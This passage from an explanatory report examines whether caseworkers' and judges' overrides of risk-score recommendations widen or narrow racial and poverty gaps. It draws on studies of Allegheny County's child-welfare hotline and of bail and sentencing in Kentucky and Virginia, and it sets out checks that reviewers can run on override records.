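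2. Among cases with the same score, compare how often workers override the recommendation for each group. Count overrides that make the decision harsher separately from those that make it more lenient.
3. Use outcomes to check whether differences in risk account for the remaining gap.

### Three gaps at the Allegheny hotline

Fogliato and colleagues provide the figures for the first step. They compared 12,680 reports from the 19 months before Allegheny County introduced its tool with 10,946 from the 17 months afterwards, excluding reports that the county had to investigate by law. To assess the algorithm alone, they calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the same share of reports as its workers did, starting with the highest scores.

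| Share of reports screened in | With a Black child | Other reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Algorithm alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The gap stayed at 9 points after the county introduced the tool, and it would have been 15 if the county had followed the scores. On this first test, overrides did not bring back a bias the algorithm had removed. An agency would have more reason to worry if following the scores would produce a gap of 3 points but its workers' decisions produced one of 9.

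Comparisons should hold the number of investigations constant, because a gap depends partly on how many cases the agency investigates. A hotline that investigated every report, for example, would have no gap.

Fogliato and colleagues made the same comparison for poverty. Before the tool, workers screened in 66% of reports from neighbourhoods where at least a fifth of households were poor and 61% of other reports, a gap of 5 points. With the tool, they screened in 58% and 57%, a gap of 1 point. The algorithm alone would have screened in 65% and 54%, a gap of 11 points. This measure describes the neighbourhood, not the family's own income, and the differences by poverty in the researchers' regression were not statistically significant at their chosen 1% level.

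### Overrides at the same score

Workers can narrow an algorithm's gap and still be harsher on one group at every score. Suppose a hotline receives 100 reports about Black families and 100 about white families, and the recommendation is to investigate only those with high scores:

| | Black families | White families |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 60 reports, workers investigate 65% | 40 reports, workers investigate 60% |
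| Low scores | 40 reports, workers investigate 40% | 60 reports, workers investigate 35% |
| Investigations by workers | 55 | 45 |
| Investigations by the algorithm alone | 60 | 40 |

The gap in investigation rates between the groups is 10 points when workers decide and 20 points when the algorithm decides alone. Yet at both score levels, workers are 5 points more likely to investigate a Black family. Their overall gap is smaller only because the scores differ between the groups and workers follow them less closely than the algorithm does.

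Something similar seems to have happened in Allegheny. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied reports from August 2016 to May 2018, counting each child on a report separately. They assumed that the algorithm alone would have screened in for investigation every child with a score of 15 or more, using scores the county had recalculated after the glitch. On that assumption, the algorithm would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 points. Workers using the tool screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

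To explain the narrowing, Cheng and colleagues counted overrides in each direction. Workers closed reports that the algorithm would have investigated for 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children. They investigated reports that it would have closed for 13.1% and 19.5%. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 29.5%, but its own counts of children yield 19.5%.)

These shares make workers look more lenient towards Black families. But the algorithm recommended investigation for many more Black children, which gave workers more of those recommendations to override. Dividing by the number of children who received each recommendation reverses the pattern:

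| Override, as a share of the children with that recommendation | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Closed despite a recommendation to investigate | 31% | 35% |
| Investigated despite a recommendation to close | 45% | 40% |

Workers were therefore slightly less likely to override in a Black child's favour and slightly more likely to override towards an investigation. Differences in risk within the two broad score bands may explain part of this. Among children with scores of 15 or more, 52% of Black children and 44% of white children had the mandatory flag for the highest placement risk. A reviewer should compare children with exactly the same score, or at least use narrow bands.

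Fogliato and colleagues compared reports more closely, using a regression that adjusted for the score, the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds that workers would investigate a report were about 1.5 times as high if it involved a Black child. For example, a report with a 50% chance of being investigated if no child on it was Black would have had about a 60% chance if one was. The difference was much the same before and after the county introduced the tool.

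Fogliato and colleagues conclude that workers did not override differently by race, meaning that a higher score moved decisions by about the same amount in both groups. Decisions could still differ between the groups by a constant amount at every score, which would give the groups different override rates. The regression cannot show whether such a difference came from bias or from facts about the families that are missing from the data.

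### Why Allegheny workers departed from the scores

Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Six of the screeners and three of the supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with county services, and too low if they had little. Earlier research suggests that Black families have more contact with these services on average. Workers who discounted the score for this reason could therefore have narrowed the racial gap without thinking about race.

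In one case, a judge had asked the county to look into a family after a child's juvenile probation hearing. The family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener thought investigating would achieve little because the child was already in custody, and wanted to close the report.

Four screeners and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on race. Five screeners said they considered it, because they believed that people report Black families too readily. One supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". Cheng and colleagues also suspect that discussing reports with colleagues dilutes individual biases, but did not test this.

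The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers showed workers the racial gaps before asking about them. The workers' explanations fit the figures but may partly be attempts to make sense of a result they had just seen.

Cheng and colleagues first reported that the narrower gap came with lower accuracy. The algorithm alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, and workers were right for 46.5%. They counted a decision to investigate as right if the county removed the child from home within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to close the report as right if neither happened.

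In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that some of the data contained errors and recommended different rules for excluding cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. Workers were right for 50.4% of children and the algorithm alone for 48.4%. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. The measure would be hard to interpret even with perfect records, because an investigation can itself lead to a removal, and workers said they were judging immediate safety rather than the chance of removal over two years.

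The result on race held up better. In the new data, the racial gap was 17.9 points for the algorithm alone and 7.1 points for workers using it. However, the number of investigations was no longer roughly equal in the two cases. With a threshold of 15, the algorithm alone would have selected 59% of the Black and white children for investigation, while workers selected 47%.

The counts in the extended analysis show that the algorithm's gap would be well above the workers' 7.1 points at two other thresholds. Investigating every child with a score of 10 or more would produce a gap of 13.9 points, and investigating only the 27% of children with the mandatory flag would produce a gap of 11.7 points.

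### Whether introducing the tool narrowed the gap

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied what changed when the county gave its workers the tool. Their data cover 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019, all of which the county could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report with a Black child than one with at least one white child and no Black children. The gap fell by 3.3 points after the county introduced the tool.

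The gap in home removals within three months of a report also fell, by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. This estimate is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly no change to a fall of 3.5 points. To separate the tool's effect from other trends, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared these reports with the abuse reports that the county must investigate by law, which the tool could not affect.

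Most of the change came from reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the screening gap fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. For many of these reports, the default is to investigate. The pattern of errors suggests that the tool disproportionately added high-risk white families to the county's investigations. A smaller gap therefore does not necessarily mean that the county investigated fewer Black families, and an agency with that goal should track the number of investigations in each group as well as the gap.

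Rittenhouse and colleagues object to Cheng's comparison because nobody ever used the algorithm alone as a policy. The objection matters for judging whether the county was right to adopt the tool, since the alternative was workers deciding without it. But knowing what would happen without overrides helps us judge them, and the algorithm alone gives an estimate of that.

The two main findings can both be true. In the invented hotline, suppose a new default leads workers to investigate 70% of high-scoring reports in both groups, while their other decisions stay the same. They would then investigate 58 Black families and 49 white families, so the default would narrow their gap from 10 points to 9. The algorithm alone would still have a gap of 20 points.

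The studies are harder to reconcile on whether the gap changed at all:

| Study | Reports from | Gap before | Gap with workers using the tool | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 2015–2017 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2015–2018 | 11.3 | 9 | 20 |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 2015–2018 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 2010–2019 | 10.9 | 7.6 | Not calculated |

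The baseline period may explain part of the difference. Rittenhouse and colleagues averaged the gap over more than six years before the tool, while the other studies used 19 months. If the gap had already narrowed by 2015, the longer baseline would overstate the tool's effect, but they checked for such a trend and found no consistent one. They also found that the overall gap fell sharply in the year the tool arrived and then widened part of the way back, though the fall lasted among high-scoring reports. This widening would make the effect look smaller over a longer follow-up, so it cannot explain why the study with the longest follow-up found the larger effect.

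Imprecision may explain more. Fogliato's published percentages are whole numbers, so rounding could hide a change of up to 2 points. If about half the reports involved a Black child, chance could move the estimated change by another 2.5 points either way. Fogliato's regression also suggested a narrower gap among reports with the mandatory flag, where Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Fogliato's result is therefore weak evidence against a fall of 3.3 points.

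The studies also count cases differently. Fogliato and colleagues compared reports with a Black child with all other reports, while Cheng's team compared individual children, which gives large families more weight. Exclusions also affect the estimates. Cheng's estimate of the earlier gap fell from 11.3 points to 7.8 with new data and new exclusion rules.

An evaluation the county commissioned gives some reason to doubt that the gap narrowed. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) found that the share of children screened in had been falling, and that the tool and accompanying policies halted the decline. The effect was larger for Black children, which would tend to widen the gap compared with the earlier trend.

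Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also describe a change that could distort any before-and-after comparison. The county had required a home visit before some screening decisions if the household included a child under seven. It lowered that age to four at about the time it introduced the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues knew of no related changes in procedure, and they adjusted for children's ages but not for a change in how the county treated each age group.

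The 2026 evaluation discloses that two of its three authors built the tool under contract to the county. Its data are the most extensive, and the effect on high-scoring reports fits what a default should do, but an independent team should repeat the analysis. In Grimon and Mills's randomised trial, access to a score also narrowed the racial gap among low-risk children, although only about 4% of the children in that county's system were Black.

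### Whether outcomes justify the remaining gap

A gap in investigation rates may be justified if one group's children are in more danger. Suppose 20 of 100 children in reports about Black families would come to harm without an investigation, and 10 of 100 in reports about white families. Screeners investigate 80% of the children in danger in both groups, but 50% of the safe Black children and 40% of the safe white children. So they investigate 56 Black children and 44 white children, a gap of 12 percentage points.

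If screeners had investigated 40% of the safe children in each group, they would have investigated 48 of the Black children. The difference in danger accounts for 4 points of the gap, and the other 8 are unwarranted.

An agency does not know which of the children it investigated would have been safe without its help, so Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated a range for the gap between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They measured that potential by whether the child would enter foster care within six months if left at home. This unwarranted gap was about 9 to 10 points before the tool and 6 to 7 afterwards, so by this measure differences in risk explained little of the overall gap in either period.

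Workers made both kinds of error more often in reports about Black families than in those about white families, before and after the tool arrived, though both became less common in each group after it arrived. With the tool, workers closed a report and the county removed a child within six months in 2.7% of reports about Black families and 1.2% of those about white families. They investigated without a removal in 41% of reports about Black families and 36% of those about white families. Closing more reports about Black families without getting better at choosing which to close could reduce needless investigations but leave more children in danger.

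The choice of outcome can hide bias. If caseworkers or courts remove Black children more readily, using removal as the outcome will overstate the danger to those children and make the screening gap look more justified than it is. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite Michigan research by Baron and others, who found that reports involving Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than reports involving white children with the same potential for maltreatment. An agency should repeat the check with an outcome it does not control, such as hospital treatment for injuries.

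### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

In Kentucky's courts, overrides seem to have widened a racial gap in bail decisions. Albright's 2019 paper *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* examined the state's recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. According to Fogliato and colleagues' summary, the gap grew because judges overrode these recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and because judges in counties with larger white populations followed them more often.

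Kentucky's judges often overrode the tool. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that after risk assessment became mandatory, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose four points, from 63% to 67%. The share would have risen 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

In later work on Kentucky, Albright again found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. This comparison, described in the second step, gives good reason to suspect bias but does not prove it, because judges could have had outside information that differed between the groups.

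Differences between counties in how often judges override the recommendation can create a racial gap even if every judge treats defendants equally. Suppose one county has 90 white and 10 Black low-risk defendants, and its judges release 80% of each group without money bail. Another county has 50 of each, and its judges release 40% of each group. Across both counties, 66% of white defendants and 47% of Black defendants go free without money bail. A reviewer who looks only at the state's totals might blame individual judges for a gap that comes from uneven use of the recommendation. Training judges to treat defendants equally would not change this gap, so the reviewer would need to find out why the second county's judges override so often.

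A gap can also grow while both groups benefit. If a recommendation raises release from 30% to 50% for white defendants and from 30% to 42% for Black defendants, the gap grows from zero to 8 points. The agency still has to explain why Black defendants gained less, but withdrawing the recommendation would leave both groups worse off.

The results from Kentucky and Allegheny look less contradictory when people with the same score are compared. In both places, officials tended to make harsher decisions about Black people than about white people. Kentucky's recommendation was lenient, so judges could widen the gap by overriding it more often for Black defendants. Allegheny's strongest default was to investigate, which raised the investigation rate for white families whose reports workers might otherwise have closed. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it by changing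 the direction of a default.

Stevenson and Doleac studied risk assessment in sentencing in Virginia. Fogliato and colleagues cite their work among studies in which tools rarely reduced imprisonment as much as simulations had predicted, largely because judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. Such differences can also create racial gaps, as the two-county example shows. In sentencing, though, judges may also override differently because they have different goals. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe research on whether algorithms worsen disparities, including the Kentucky and Virginia studies, as mixed.

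Uneven compliance can affect poor people in the same way. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Skeem and others as evidence that uneven compliance widened the gap between poor and rich people after a risk tool was introduced. In Allegheny, the gap between poorer and other neighbourhoods shrank from 5 points to 1. An agency therefore cannot assume that its own workers will repeat either pattern.

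### How outside information can carry bias

Outside information usually reaches a screener through other people, who may have treated the groups differently before the call.

**Who is reported.** About 13.5% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but more than half of the reports to its child protection system involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that differences in risk, including those linked to poverty, are likely a major cause of such gaps. They also cite older studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and more likely to overlook it if the child was white.

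One Allegheny screener described a 15-year-old white boy who had not seen a dentist for five years and needed nine root canals. The screener believed that the dentist had failed to report him because he was white. That was a guess about the dentist's motive, but no override review can cover children whom nobody reports, because they have no score to override.

Biased reporting also changes how much a caller's statement should raise the estimated risk. Suppose the earlier likelihood ratio of 3 for a teacher's report of a drunk mother holds for white families, but teachers suspect Black mothers more readily and report them as drunk in 36% of harmful cases and 24% of harmless ones. The ratio for Black families is then 1.5. The same report should raise a 10% risk to 25% for a white family but to 14% for a Black family, which is below the 20% threshold for an investigation.

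A screener who used a ratio of 3 for both races would investigate too many Black families while appearing to treat everyone alike. To address this, the screener can ask every caller what they saw. Using a different ratio for each race would be impractical because anti-discrimination law applies to child welfare investigations and nobody is likely to know the ratios.

Rittenhouse and colleagues' counts imply that Allegheny's workers investigated about 69% of reports from law enforcement and 31% of those from anonymous callers. Police may report more serious cases and give more detail, so the gap could be reasonable. But if officers visit some neighbourhoods more often than others, trusting their reports will carry that imbalance into the screening decisions.

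Workers may also discount reports because they suspect the callers are biased. One of the screeners who considered race told Cheng and colleagues that many reports about African American families were "bogus". If that is true of a particular report, closing it corrects the caller's mistake. But a screener who believes it about these reports in general could miss a Black child in danger. The screener therefore needs to base the override on a fact about the report itself, such as that the caller objected to swearing but described no harm.

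The screener in the call about the eight-year-old boy learned of his grandmother only by asking what had changed. If screeners ask that question more often about families who remind them of their own, those families will have more reassuring facts on file. The overrides as a group will then be biased, even if each one rests on a true fact.

Records can be uneven in the same way. A screener in Allegheny pointed out that families with private insurance see private therapists, whose records the county does not have. A clean county file may mean either that a family has no problems or that it paid for help elsewhere. Extra facts do not necessarily correct this. In the survey described earlier, the less accurate bail judges gave more weight to demographic facts, mainly race.

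### What a reviewer can check

The override record gives a reviewer a starting point. The reviewer should add the family's group from the agency's database and compare cases with the same score in the same office. Several comparisons are possible:

- **Facts.** Among reports with a recommendation to investigate, how often does the record mention a reassuring fact, such as a relative who can help? If it does so for 30% of white families and 15% of Black families, the reviewer should find out whether screeners asked both groups about relatives.
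- **Questions.** "No relative available" can mean that the caller said so or that the screener never asked. If the hotline records calls, the reviewer can listen to a random sample from each group and count how often screeners asked.
- **Sources.** Do screeners accept an unverified statement from the same kind of caller equally often for each group?
- **Use of the same fact.** When a custody feud or a parent's treatment appears in two files with the same score, does it lead to the same decision?
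- **Rules.** An agency policy may produce the difference, as when probation officers raised the ratings of people convicted of sexual offences. The agency should then review the policy itself.

Checking overrides for bias requires the random sample of cases where workers followed the recommendation. If a screener overrides a recommendation to investigate a white family because a grandmother has moved in, but follows the same recommendation for a Black family in the same situation, only the white family's case appears in the override log.

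A supervisor who has not seen the case can also decide it again from a copy without names, addresses or any mention of race. Screeners often learn a child's race from the caller's description or the county's records, so different decisions on the edited copies would suggest that knowing the child's race had affected the original ones. Editing the file does not remove bias from the caller's account, and clues such as the name of a school may still reveal the family's background.

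Comparing individual workers requires more cases than most agencies expect. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less among 29 Allegheny screeners after the county introduced the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in consistency among 11 screeners, but warned that their sample was probably too small. A screener who handled ten reports from each racial group could easily show a 20-percentage-point gap by chance.

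The strongest check is for the hotline to investigate a random sample of the reports closed by override, as suggested earlier, and compare the results by group. Suppose investigators find a child in serious danger in 24% of the white families and 12% of the Black families. This would suggest that screeners accepted more risk before investigating a white family. With 50 families in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 27 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With 300 in each group, the interval narrows to about 6 to 18 points.

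Even a clear difference between these averages can be misleading. Suppose screeners judge risk accurately and close every report below 20%. If most of the white families' closed reports have a risk of 18% and most of the Black families' have a risk of 5%, investigators will find more danger among the white families, even though the screeners used the same threshold for everyone. The reviewer should therefore compare reports that were close calls in both groups, which is easier if screeners wrote down their estimate of the risk before deciding.
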